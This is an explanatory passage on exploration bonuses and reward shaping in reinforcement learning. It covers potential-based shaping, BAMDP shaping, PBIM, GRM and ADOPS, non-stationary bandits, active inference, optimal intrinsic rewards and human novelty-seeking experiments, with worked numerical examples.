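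In the 20-room building, the designer might set Φ to k/20 in room k, and to 0 in room 20. With γ = 0.99, going from room 5 to room 6 earns a bonus of 0.99 × 0.30 − 0.25, or 0.047, while taking a wrong door from room 6 back to room 1 earns a bonus of −0.25. The return for walking straight to room 20 drops from 0.83 to 0.78, and the return for collecting coins in room 1 drops from 0.10 to 0.05, so both drop by Φ(room 1), which is 0.05.

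A plain bonus of 0.05 for every step forward, with nothing deducted for going back, changes the best policy. Walking to room 20 has a mixed return of about 1.7, while walking to room 19, taking the wrong door and starting again has one of about 4.8, so the best policy never finishes. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a real case in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving towards a goal, learned to ride in small circles.

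Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying the task reward by a positive constant, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

### Shaping as a first guess

Because the payments cancel, shaping can help only by changing how the agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows how for agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return from each action in each state. An agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). The potential is therefore an initial guess at how good each state is, which the agent corrects through experience.

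The true optimal value of each state seems to be the ideal potential, because every best action then earns a combined reward of exactly 0 and every other action earns less. The agent could in principle tell them apart after one step. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid with a goal in the far corner. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle.

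When the value estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try each one, perhaps several times. When they start at −1, a poor action can look better than the untried ones after a single try, so the agent keeps choosing it. Neither agent found the best policy in time, even though both had the best possible potential and the bonus left that policy unchanged.

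Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state where the attempt continues, which has much the same effect as choosing better starting values. But terminal potentials must stay at zero, so the shift can make ending an attempt look much better or worse than it is. They also show that a potential with a continuous range of values sometimes gives the wrong signal. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 10, a step in the right direction earns a negative reward if it raises the potential by less than about 0.1.

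### Why novelty bonuses do not cancel

A count bonus rewards the agent for entering a room but doesn't subtract that reward when the agent leaves, so an agent that walks back and forth between two rooms collects a bonus in both directions. The bonus also depends on the agent's history, so no fixed score Φ(s) can reproduce it.

Forbes and colleagues show how such a bonus leads an agent to "procrastinate". Suppose an agent with γ = 0.995 stands next to a goal with reward 1, and its current square gives a bonus of 0.025 divided by the number of times the agent has occupied it in this episode. Waiting one step reduces the discounted value of the goal by 0.005. The second visit gives a bonus of 0.0125, the third 0.0083 and the fourth 0.00625. The best policy for the mixed reward therefore waits three steps before finishing the task.

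### Learning as a decision problem

*BAMDP Shaping*, by Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, handles the dependence on history by making the history part of the state. It treats learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it starts with a probability for each possibility. Its state in the BAMDP combines its physical state s with the history h of everything it has observed. Each step updates both, and the rewards and transitions are averages over the possible environments, weighted by their probability given the history.

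A policy for a BAMDP specifies an action for every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm, covering both how to explore and how to use the results. The best such policy is the optimal Bayesian policy, which Kolter and Ng's BEB approximates.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed giving 21 units of food per step. Moving to a nearby bush costs 5. There is a 10% chance that the bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. With γ = 0.95, the caterpillar has three options:

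- Staying on the weed for ever is worth 21/0.05 = 420.
- Moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth 280.
- Moving to the bush, trying it once and returning to the weed if it is empty is worth 600.

Many standard algorithms choose actions as though they would learn nothing more. Such an algorithm compares 420 with 280 and never leaves the weed. A bonus for visiting the bush could correct this mistake.

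Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{\big[V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)\big]}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

Here h₀ is the initial history. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its physical position if it had learned nothing yet, and the value of information is the change due to what it has observed. For the caterpillar on the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. If it knows that the bush has food, its total value is 2,845, so the value of information is 2,245. If it knows that the bush is empty, its total value is 420, so the value of information is −180, which is negative because the news is worse than it expected. The average value of information over both cases is about 62.

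Under this split, count-based, prediction-error and entropy bonuses stand in for the value of information, and a reward for getting closer to a known goal stands in for the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent when it tracks neither value well, as prediction error does when the agent faces a noisy TV.

### Potentials over what the agent has seen

A potential can now depend on the whole history, for example on how many different rooms the agent has visited. Lidayan and colleagues call the resulting reward a BAMDP potential-based shaping function, or BAMPF:

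$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Over the agent's lifetime, the potentials cancel as before and leave −φ(h₀), which is the same for every learning algorithm. A BAMPF therefore never changes which learning algorithm is best. Provably, no other form can guarantee this for all learning problems. Over a finite horizon of k steps, a remainder of $\gamma^k\phi$ is left, so the algorithm that is best with the bonus can have a lower return than the true best, by up to twice the remainder's largest size. With γ = 0.99 and potentials of at most 10, that limit is about 7.3 after 100 steps but less than 0.001 after 1,000.

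This theorem suits meta-reinforcement learning, where an outer algorithm trains an agent to learn well across many tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm looks for a policy that does well in a single episode. Over an episode of N steps that begins at training step t, the potentials leave

$$\gamma^N\phi(h_{t+N}) - \phi(h_t).$$

The policy can influence φ(h_{t+N}) but not φ(h_t), because the history h_t is already complete. A policy that raises the potential during the episode therefore gets extra return that doesn't come from the task.

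Another theorem covers this setting if the potential is bounded and never falls. If it could fall, as the latest prediction error can, a policy could raise it in every episode and let it drop before the next. If it had no upper limit, like the number of different pictures seen on a television, a policy could raise it by the same amount in every episode forever. A potential that starts at 0, never falls and never exceeds 100 can rise by 1 or more in at most 100 episodes. After the last of them, the agent gains less than 1 per episode from raising the potential.

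By the same argument, for any ε > 0 there is a training step H after which a policy that maximises the shaped return comes within ε of the best possible task return. The theorem doesn't specify H. It also applies only when all episodes have the same length, so when an episode ends early, the designer must add the remaining payments at its final step.

### Bandits, levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues tested the meta-learning theorem on two-armed bandits, where one arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent did not know which was which and had ten pulls. An outer algorithm, A2C, trained the agent over many such bandits, with ten runs for each kind of reward. Without shaping, the agent tried both arms too much at first and only gradually learned to stop.

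They then set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first. With this BAMPF, the agent reached low regret sooner and still converged on the best strategy. When they used the same count directly as a bonus, the agent stuck too firmly to that arm and never reached the best regret. If the first pull pays out, there is still a 10% chance that it was the poor arm, and the agent should switch if the next two pulls fail, but the raw bonus made staying more rewarding.

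The experiment for the theorem about ordinary training used a task with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 on every pull. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far. Over 32 runs, DQN with this BAMPF tried more levers on average than DQN alone, and it still learned to pull the right lever every time. With γ = 0.9, the extra reward settled at −0.1 times the number of levers tried, but by then it was the same for every action, so it no longer affected the choice.

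They compared this with a bonus of ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. The agent kept switching between the correct lever and others even after it had found the reward. One wrong pull in ten lowers the average reward by 1 per step but raises this bonus from 0 to about 3.3, so an agent maximising the sum of reward and bonus should keep making mistakes.

The largest test used Mountain Car, in which a weak car must reach a flag on a hill. It can't drive straight up, so it has to gain momentum by first climbing the opposite slope. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The experimenters trained PPO ten times with each of several rewards:

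- A bonus of 4 times the car's distance from the lowest point helped it climb further early in training. Later the car learned to avoid the flag, because any step spent more than 0.25 units from the bottom earned more than it cost, and reaching the flag would have ended the episode.
- Using the same distance as an ordinary potential Φ(s) kept the best policy unchanged but did not help the agent learn. The experimenters suggest that the car lost the reward again each time it rolled back down, which it has to do to gain speed.
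- Using the greatest distance so far as the potential, smoothed over time, helped the car reach the flag sooner without teaching it to avoid the flag. Rolling back no longer lowered the potential.

The distance bonus and the ordinary potential use the same measurement, so comparing them isolates the effect of cancellation, which removed both the harm and the early benefit. The faster learning came from a better measurement, the greatest distance. The experimenters did not try it as a plain bonus, so the results don't show how well it would have worked without cancellation.

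Lidayan and colleagues also converted ICM's prediction error by hand, splitting it into two potentials. One was a fixed model's error on each state, and the other was a learned model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. In an eight-state world with a noisy TV, agents with the original bonus ended up watching the TV and earned almost no task reward. Agents with the converted bonus found the reward sooner than agents without any bonus and kept collecting it. But the fixed model was also made by hand, with larger errors in the states furthest from the start, where the reward lay, so the potential already steered the agent toward the reward. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that conversion is manual, although they consider it straightforward.

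### PBIM and GRM: taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues offer a conversion that needs no hand-made potential. Their method PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation) pays the usual bonus F until the last step of an episode, then takes it all back with interest:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}.$$

With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 100 steps before the end leads to a penalty of about 2.7 at the end, which is worth exactly 1 when discounted back to the step of the bonus. Whenever the agent chooses an action, the penalty for past bonuses already has a fixed discounted value, and a penalty at the end will cancel any bonus the agent receives from then on. No action can change the combined discounted value of the bonuses and penalties, so the bonus can't change which action is best.

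PBIM requires episodes that end and a bonus that does not depend on the agent's later actions. Count bonuses, ICM and RND meet the second condition, but most forms of empowerment do not. PBIM deliberately waits a long time before applying the penalty that cancels the bonuses, which makes it hard for the agent to learn that they cancel out, so it follows them for longer. But the large penalty can also temporarily teach the agent that places reached late in an episode are bad, when those may be the places it needs to explore. A normalised version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus.

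GRM (generalised reward matching) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. The subtractions must add up to exactly the bonus, and none can come before the agent receives it. A simple version subtracts the bonus after D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. With D = 0 the bonus cancels out, and with D as long as the episode GRM becomes PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward meeting their condition for preserving the best policy can be written as a GRM reward, and vice versa. If the delay is short, the agent may soon learn to ignore the bonus, while a long delay can leave it with more false impressions to unlearn.

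They tested both methods in a small MiniGrid puzzle and in Cliff Walking, where an agent must walk 13 steps along the edge of a cliff. Cliff Walking needs no bonus, and Q-learning without one learned the best route in about 500 episodes. With a plain RND bonus, the agent took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards. The normalised versions of PBIM and GRM learned at nearly the same speed as the agent without a bonus. But after 5,000 episodes, agents using the unnormalised GRM with a delay of ten steps still took longer routes on average, although in theory the bonus left the best policy unchanged. Forbes and colleagues say that an agent will unlearn such biases with enough training, but concede that choosing a good repayment schedule is not always easy.

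Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling bonuses at the end of each episode, because what the agent has learned can still help it in the next one. A BAMPF carries its potential over between episodes, so the agent gets no new credit for information it already had.

### ADOPS and *Montezuma's Revenge*

Earlier tests of PBIM and GRM used only small tasks. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents with PBIM never scored a point in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An episode there can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 a bonus from the beginning grows to about 4 × 10¹⁹ times its original size by the time PBIM subtracts it at the end. With penalties that large, the agents almost immediately learned to stand still. In the earlier tests where PBIM had worked, no episode was longer than 640 steps. Forbes, Wang and colleagues now recommend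 PBIM only for short episodes.

GRM did best in this game with a one-step delay, but over ten runs it still scored significantly lower than plain RND. The experiments also tested PIES, which steadily lowers the bonus weight, in this case to zero by halfway through training. Its score rose well at first, then fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. Keeping the best policy unchanged was little use to these agents, because they could not reach or keep a good policy without the bonus.

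Their new method, ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), changes the bonus only where it would change the ranking of an action. The agent keeps separate estimates of its future task reward and its future bonus. Let $V_E$ and $V_I$ be those estimates for the current policy in the current state, and $Q_E$ the estimated task return from the action taken. The method computes the gap

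$$\Omega = (V_E + V_I) - \big(Q_E + F + \gamma V_I(s')\big),$$

which is how far the action's mixed value falls below that of the current policy. It then adds a correction F₂ to the bonus:

$$F_2 = \begin{cases}\min(0,\ \Omega-\epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E\\ \max(0,\ \Omega) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E,\end{cases}$$

with ε a tiny positive number. If the action looks worse than the current policy for the task, the correction makes sure that it also looks worse on the mixed reward. If it looks at least as good for the task, the correction makes sure that the bonus doesn't hide this.

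Suppose the current policy is worth 10 in task reward and 4 in bonus, and an action is worth 9 in task reward and leads to a state with a discounted future bonus of 3. With an immediate bonus of 3, the action would be worth 15 in total, more than the current policy's 14, so ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 2. With an immediate bonus of 1.5, the action would be worth only 13.5, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged.

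Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does. It also works without episodes and with bonuses that depend on later actions. This doesn't contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because ADOPS uses information about the task in the form of estimated task returns. Its guarantee requires those estimates to be accurate and assumes that training doesn't settle on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state.

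Accurate estimates are hardest to get early in training, when exploration matters most. If an agent in the 20-room building has found only the coins, it will rate the correct door in room 1 slightly below the wrong one. ADOPS would then remove any bonus large enough to draw the agent away from the coins. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested ADOPES, which starts with the full bonus and phases in the correction as the estimates improve.

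In 20 runs of *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPES scored higher than plain RND, with a p-value of 0.038. Two other variants also had higher averages than RND. With three variants in the comparison, 0.038 is fairly weak evidence of an improvement. ADOPES had a much clearer advantage over PIES and GRM. Part of the difficulty may have been the bonus weight, which the experimenters copied from the original RND work. ADOPES learned faster with half that weight, which suggests that some apparent problems with a bonus's form are caused by its size.

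Cancellation also depends on the training code. If an agent rescales its bonuses between the step that adds a potential and the step that subtracts it, the two no longer cancel exactly. Stale rewards in a replay buffer can have the same effect when the potential changes. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers only fixed potentials. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still unresolved how quickly a shaping reward can change without making the learner unstable.

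## The view that lasting exploration is worth a lower ceiling

Some researchers defend exploration that never stops because many tasks change, sometimes after an agent has stopped trying alternatives. An agent that keeps exploring can earn more reward when this happens. Lasting exploration can also help an agent with little memory or a poor model of its surroundings, which may do badly even if it trains on exactly the right reward. If the task never changes and the agent can learn it perfectly, a bonus that never fades is at best harmless and may reduce the reward the agent earns.

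### The cost of settling down

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that a learner with low regret on a fixed bandit must have high regret on some bandits that change. Let $R_T$ be a learner's expected cumulative regret over T rounds on a bandit whose arms never change. Now alter the bandit so that one of the poorer arms becomes the best during a single stretch of rounds, placed at random, and then returns to normal. If the learner pulls that arm neither extremely rarely nor very often on the fixed bandit, its expected regret on the altered one satisfies

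$$R^*_T \ge C\,\frac{T}{R_T},$$

where C depends only on the arms' payoffs. On a fixed bandit, UCB's regret grows in proportion to log T, so on the altered one it must grow at least as fast as T/log T. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, that means about 14 on the fixed bandit and 72,000 on the altered one. A learner that balanced the two would have about 1,000 on each.

The proof uses the fact that a learner with low regret rarely pulls a poor arm, so there are long stretches in which it hardly pulls that arm. If the arm becomes the best during one of these stretches, the learner gets almost no evidence of the change.

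In one of their simulations, three arms gave rewards with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 over 10,000 rounds, except that the third arm's probability was 0.9 from round 3,000 to round 5,000. UCB found the improved arm quickly because it had seldom pulled that arm, so its estimate for that arm was still uncertain. After round 5,000, however, it took a very long time to return to the first arm, as much because it averaged over all past rewards as because it explored too little. Its average for the third arm now included nearly 2,000 pulls at 0.9, and bringing that average down to 0.5 would take about 8,000 pulls at 0.4.

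Garivier and Moulines propose sliding-window UCB, which uses only the last τ rounds. Old payoffs drop out of its averages, and its uncertainty estimate for an arm it hasn't tried recently grows again, so it keeps retrying such arms. In the simulation, it took much less time than ordinary UCB to respond to the changes.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which gathering information is part of the goal itself. The agent chooses the action a with the lowest expected free energy:

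$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb E\big[\ln P(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{beliefs after } o \;\Vert\; \text{beliefs before } o\big)\Big].$$

Here o is the outcome of the action, and P(o) is higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The first expectation therefore serves as the expected reward, and the second is the expected information gain. An agent that minimises G maximises their sum.

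Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, derive a simple approximation for arms that pay either 1 or 0. Up to a constant factor, the agent pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{1}{4w\,\nu_i},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's estimated chance of paying out, $\nu_i$ is the number of observations of it (including two imaginary ones that express the agent's initial beliefs) and w is the strength of the agent's preference for reward. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as 1/n, and Marković and colleagues note its resemblance to Kolter and Ng's BEB.

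They compared this rule with two strong bandit methods. Bayesian UCB is a version of UCB that loosens its threshold for a plausible payoff over time. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws a random payoff for each arm from its beliefs, raises any draw below the arm's expected payoff to that value, and pulls the arm with the highest result. All three methods updated their beliefs in the same way, so they differed only in how they chose arms. Each bandit had 10, 20, 40 or 80 arms. The best arm paid out with probability 0.55, 0.6 or 0.7, and every other arm with probability 0.5. Each result is an average over 1,000 simulated agents.

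Active inference led at first on fixed bandits, and with 10 arms its average cumulative regret was the lowest of the three for about 10,000 trials. After that, its regret grew faster than the logarithm of time because some of the 1,000 agents had settled on a wrong arm. A few such agents can dominate the average. With 10 arms and a best arm at 0.6, an efficient learner must accumulate a regret of roughly 620 over a million trials, while an agent stuck on a wrong arm accumulates 100,000. If only one agent in a hundred got stuck early, the average regret would rise by about 1,000.

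The agents that got stuck had explored too little, as Kolter and Ng's proof about fast-shrinking bonuses would suggest. The best value of w fell as the number of trials rose, so longer runs needed a larger bonus. Marković and colleagues tried lowering w over time, but their simple schedule did not make the method efficient in the long run. Some of the early lead also came from tuning, since they chose w = 0.1 because it gave low regret at 10,000 trials on these same bandits.

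Marković and colleagues then let the best arm change at random, on average once every 25 to 200 trials. Active inference had lower regret per trial than both rivals in every condition, although its lead narrowed as the problems became harder. In another set of tests, every switch also gave all the arms new random payoffs. Active inference's lead grew with difficulty in these tests, but in the easiest condition, with 10 arms and a switch every 200 trials, Bayesian UCB beat the approximate active inference rule and matched the exact one. The researchers expect active inference to do even worse with fewer than 10 arms and less than one switch per 1,000 trials.

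The switching agents had a smaller bonus than the fixed-bandit agents, 0.5/ν instead of 2.5/ν, because their w was 0.5 instead of 0.1. Their exploration lasted because the shared learning rule made them forget. After each outcome, the rule moves the agent's beliefs about every arm partway back to their starting point, and further if the outcome suggests a switch. At a switch rate of 1%, beliefs typically fade by about 1% per trial. Suppose the agent has 20 observations of an arm that yields 0.5 and is now pulling one that yields 0.6. After nearly 190 trials, the first arm's count has faded to below 5, so its bonus exceeds the 0.1 difference in reward and the agent tries it again.

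All three methods forgot in this way, so forgetting alone doesn't explain why active inference did better. Marković and colleagues also gave every agent the true switch rate, which an agent would usually have to estimate in practice.

For problems that do not change, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove that active inference can both learn the truth and keep its regret under control. Their agent maximises β times the expected information gain minus the expected cost of its action. The main condition is that β must always be large enough for at least one available action to be worth its cost. Over the first T steps, the average probability that the agent gives to wrong hypotheses is then at most

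$$\frac{\beta H_0}{A\,T},$$

where $H_0$ is its initial uncertainty and A measures how well its observations separate the right hypothesis from the wrong ones. The limit rises with β, so the guarantee weakens if the agent is more curious than it needs to be. In a simple simulated problem, raising β beyond a sufficient level only added regret. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a high β and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. They acknowledge that their results can degrade when the environment changes, so their theorems are a better argument for temporary curiosity than for permanent curiosity.

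### Rewards for limited agents

A lasting bonus can also help in a task whose rules never change, if the agent isn't capable of learning the best policy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, separate the reward that trains an agent from the measure that grades it. They call the grade fitness, by analogy with an animal's reproductive success, and define the optimal reward as

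$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb E_{E}\,\mathbb E_{h}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here E is an environment from the range the agent may face, h is the agent's lifetime history there when it learns from reward r, and F(h) is its fitness. The candidates for r include the task reward, so by definition the optimal reward must do at least as well, but whether it does better depends on the agent.

In their foraging experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3-by-3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

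The bird learns a model of its world and always follows the plan that looks best under that model. The model uses only the bird's current observation, with no memory of where it has recently looked. After eating a worm in one corridor, the bird predicts more worms there. Singh and colleagues used a weighted combination of a reward for eating and a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. They searched for the best pair of weights and tested each reward in 200 sampled environments.

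| Training reward | Weight on eating | Weight on recency bonus | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Task reward alone | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the task reward alone, the bird usually got stuck and did far worse than a bird moving at random. With the best reward, it went through the corridors systematically and ate a worm about every 24 steps. A fading bonus would not have been enough, because the bird has to start a new search after every meal. Potential-based shaping would not have worked either, because it preserves the best policy under the bird's faulty model, and that policy was causing the failure.

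Lasting exploration raised the performance this bird could reach, but a more capable agent would not need the bonus. By a rough count, a bird that remembered where it had looked could eat a worm about every nine steps, or more than 1,000 in a lifetime. If the designer can give the agent a memory, doing so would help much more than adjusting its reward.

In another of their experiments, an agent lived for 20,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of its life. Of the 54,000 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried, the best gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty when it opened a box, so the agent practised opening boxes before there was anything to eat and was ready when the food arrived. An ordinary shaping reward might have worn off by then. They argue that success over a whole life usually depends more on how efficiently an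 agent learns than on the policy it would eventually reach.

The best reward depends on the agent and on the environments used in the search, so it could fail in a different kind of environment. The search also requires simulating many lifetimes, although later algorithms reduce this computation by using gradients to adjust an intrinsic reward as the agent learns.

### People who keep looking

Evolution may have given people a lasting taste for exploration for similar reasons. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how far that taste persists when it doesn't help. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking on one of three discs below each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. A path of six images led to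 the goals, but one disc below the fourth image led into a region of 50 images, where two of the three discs led to another image in the region at random. The region contained no goals and worked much like a noisy TV with a remote control.

Participants knew there were three goals, but everyone reached the same one because the chance of reaching another was about one in 100 million. The experimenters randomly varied how much that goal was worth, so some participants found 2 francs and could hope for more, while others found 4 francs and knew nothing better existed. The analysis covered 57 of the 63 people recruited.

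After finding their goal, people in the 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the random region. Their searching did not decline from the second round to the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, although they had nothing to gain. Few of these people can have been lost, since 30 of the 57 later drew the whole path to the goal correctly.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of these choices. Three chose actions according to a weighted sum of estimated future money and estimated future intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise or information gain, depending on the model. The fourth used money alone. The novelty model fitted best, with novelty defined as minus the logarithm of how often a person had seen an image. It predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared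 with 33% by chance. An agent seeking information gain would eventually have lost interest in the region.

Modirshanechi and colleagues attribute the differences between the groups to "reward optimism", the expectation of finding something better than what one already has. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the value of the goal must have affected how long they searched. But a 2-franc goal is also less attractive to return to, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate optimism. The models had up to 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe them as summaries of the data, not as established accounts of how people think.

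The experiment shows that people can keep exploring after exploration stops being useful, as RND did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the network never changed and the only downside of extra clicks was the time they took, so we can't conclude that people would be better off without this habit.

### How much change makes exploration worthwhile

Suppose an agent's usual action always pays 1.0. Another action pays 0.9, but on each step there is a one in D chance that it improves to 1.1 and stays there. The agent can discover this only by trying it. If the agent has T steps left and checks once, halfway through, the check costs 0.1. With a probability of about T/(2D), it reveals an improvement worth 0.1 on each of the T/2 remaining steps. The check is therefore worthwhile if

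$$\frac{T}{2D}\cdot\frac{T}{2} > 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T > 2\sqrt{D}.$$

Even if the improvement takes a million steps to arrive on average, a single check is worthwhile for any agent with more than 2,000 steps left. An agent with a very long life should check about every $\sqrt{2D}$ steps, or every 1,400 here. Checking that often lowers its reward by only about 0.00007 per step, so an agent can keep exploring permanently with very little loss of performance on a fixed task. Noise increases the reward lost to each check. If the agent needs 100 tries to tell 0.9 from 1.1, it must have about 20,000 steps left for a check to be worthwhile.

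The window in sliding-window UCB follows a similar square-root rule. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of

$$\tau = 2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln T}{\Upsilon}}$$

rounds, where Υ is the number of changes. Over a million rounds, this gives about 2,350 rounds for ten changes and 235 for a thousand. With no changes, the best window is the whole history, and the method becomes ordinary UCB. The designer has to know roughly how many changes to expect.

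A faster-changing environment doesn't always call for more exploration, because information can go out of date before the agent uses it. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, show that Thompson sampling can do badly in changing environments because it ignores how long information will stay useful. Their alternative, predictive sampling, gives less priority to information that will soon be out of date, and outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated. In simulations reported in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), predictive sampling chose the action that looked best more often than Thompson sampling did. Its advantage was larger where information lasted less time. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) develops the same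 idea and approximates the resulting policy with a model trained by supervised learning.

Lasting exploration is most useful when the environment changes often enough for the agent to encounter changes in its lifetime, but rarely enough for it to benefit from what it finds. The agent must also be able to learn. If it has a frozen policy with no memory, each check for changes reduces its reward and cannot improve its behaviour.

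### Exploring again after a change

An agent could instead let its bonus fade and restore it when something unexpected happens. People seem to do something like this. In *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), 12 people searched for a goal image in a network with ten other images, each offering four actions. They took 118 actions on average in the first round, whereas random choices would have taken about 10,000. In the next four rounds they needed fewer than 20. The experimenters then swapped two images on the path without telling the participants. In the following round they explored again, but needed only 68 actions on average to find the goal.

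In the model Xu and colleagues fitted to these choices, novelty guides the search before the first reward, and surprise makes the agent learn faster after an unexpected transition. People kept choosing the right actions in the parts of the network that had not changed, so they didn't have to start over.

A revived bonus works well here because the swapped images lay on the usual path to the goal, where people were bound to notice them. It would not help an agent whose usual action still gives a reward of 1.0 while the reward for an untried action has risen from 0.9 to 1.1. Nothing the agent sees has changed, so nothing would trigger the bonus. Garivier and Moulines's lower bound is based on this kind of change. To detect it, an agent has to keep checking other actions occasionally, and can explore more thoroughly if a check turns up something new.

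Responding to detected changes does have an advantage over forgetting at a constant rate. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that sliding-window UCB, with any window length, falls short of the best achievable worst-case regret even when there is at most one change. An agent can also ignore changes that don't affect which arm is best. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) presents ARMSWITCH, an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{KST}$, where K is the number of arms and S is the number of times the best arm changes. If payoffs change 1,000 times but the best arm changes only ten times, this bound is about a tenth of what it would be if every change counted.

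The trigger also has to distinguish change from ordinary randomness, or static on a screen would keep restoring the bonus. The learning rule that Marković and colleagues used does this by comparing how likely an outcome is after a switch with how likely it is without one. An outcome that is equally likely either way is not evidence of a switch, however unpredictable it is.

### When it is rational to stop short

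A lower ceiling need not be a mistake even in a fixed world. Suppose an agent has H steps left and one action that always pays 0.5. A second action either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives the first possibility a probability of 1%. If it tries the second action once and then keeps whichever is better, its expected total is

$$0.01\,H + 0.99 \times 0.5\,(H-1) = 0.505H - 0.495.$$

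Never trying the second action gives 0.5H. Trying it is worthwhile only if H is greater than 99. With 50 steps left, the optimal Bayesian policy never tries it, so it misses the best policy in one case in a hundred. A bonus large enough to force the trial would find the better action in those cases, but would lower the agent's expected reward.

If the agent also believed that the second action might improve later, the optimal Bayesian policy would retry it whenever the expected benefit of checking exceeded the reward given up, without needing a bonus. Such a policy is rarely feasible to compute, so a lasting bonus serves as a crude substitute. How well it works depends on whether its size and timing suit the changes that occur.

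## Which tasks gain and which lose from a bonus

A bonus lowers final performance on some tasks and raises it on others, in a few cases by a factor of hundreds. Experiments that train the same agent with and without a bonus clearly show both effects but include far fewer clear cases of the trade-off, in which the agent with the bonus leads early and then falls behind. The rarity of a task's reward is a poor guide to whether the task needs a bonus, although researchers usually judge by it.

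### The Atari benchmark

In the first tests on Atari games, in 2015, Stadie and colleagues reported that agents with either of two bonuses learned much faster than an ε-greedy agent on 14 games, and often kept improving after the ε-greedy agent had levelled off. They had picked games on which earlier methods did badly, so the test gave little evidence about ordinary tasks.

By 2019 researchers had proposed many more bonuses, but had tested them with different learners, training lengths and versions of the games. Ali Taïga and colleagues removed these differences by adding each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements, and training it for 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and compared pseudo-counts, ICM and RND with plain ε-greedy exploration.

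On that game, RND and pseudo-counts both averaged about 5,000 points over five runs, far more than ε-greedy. The bonuses did not help on six other games that Bellemare and colleagues had classified as hard to explore because of their sparse rewards. They did about as well as ε-greedy on five of these and clearly worse on *Gravitar*. On a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on every game except *Seaquest*, while RND and ICM did about as well as ε-greedy but never beat it.

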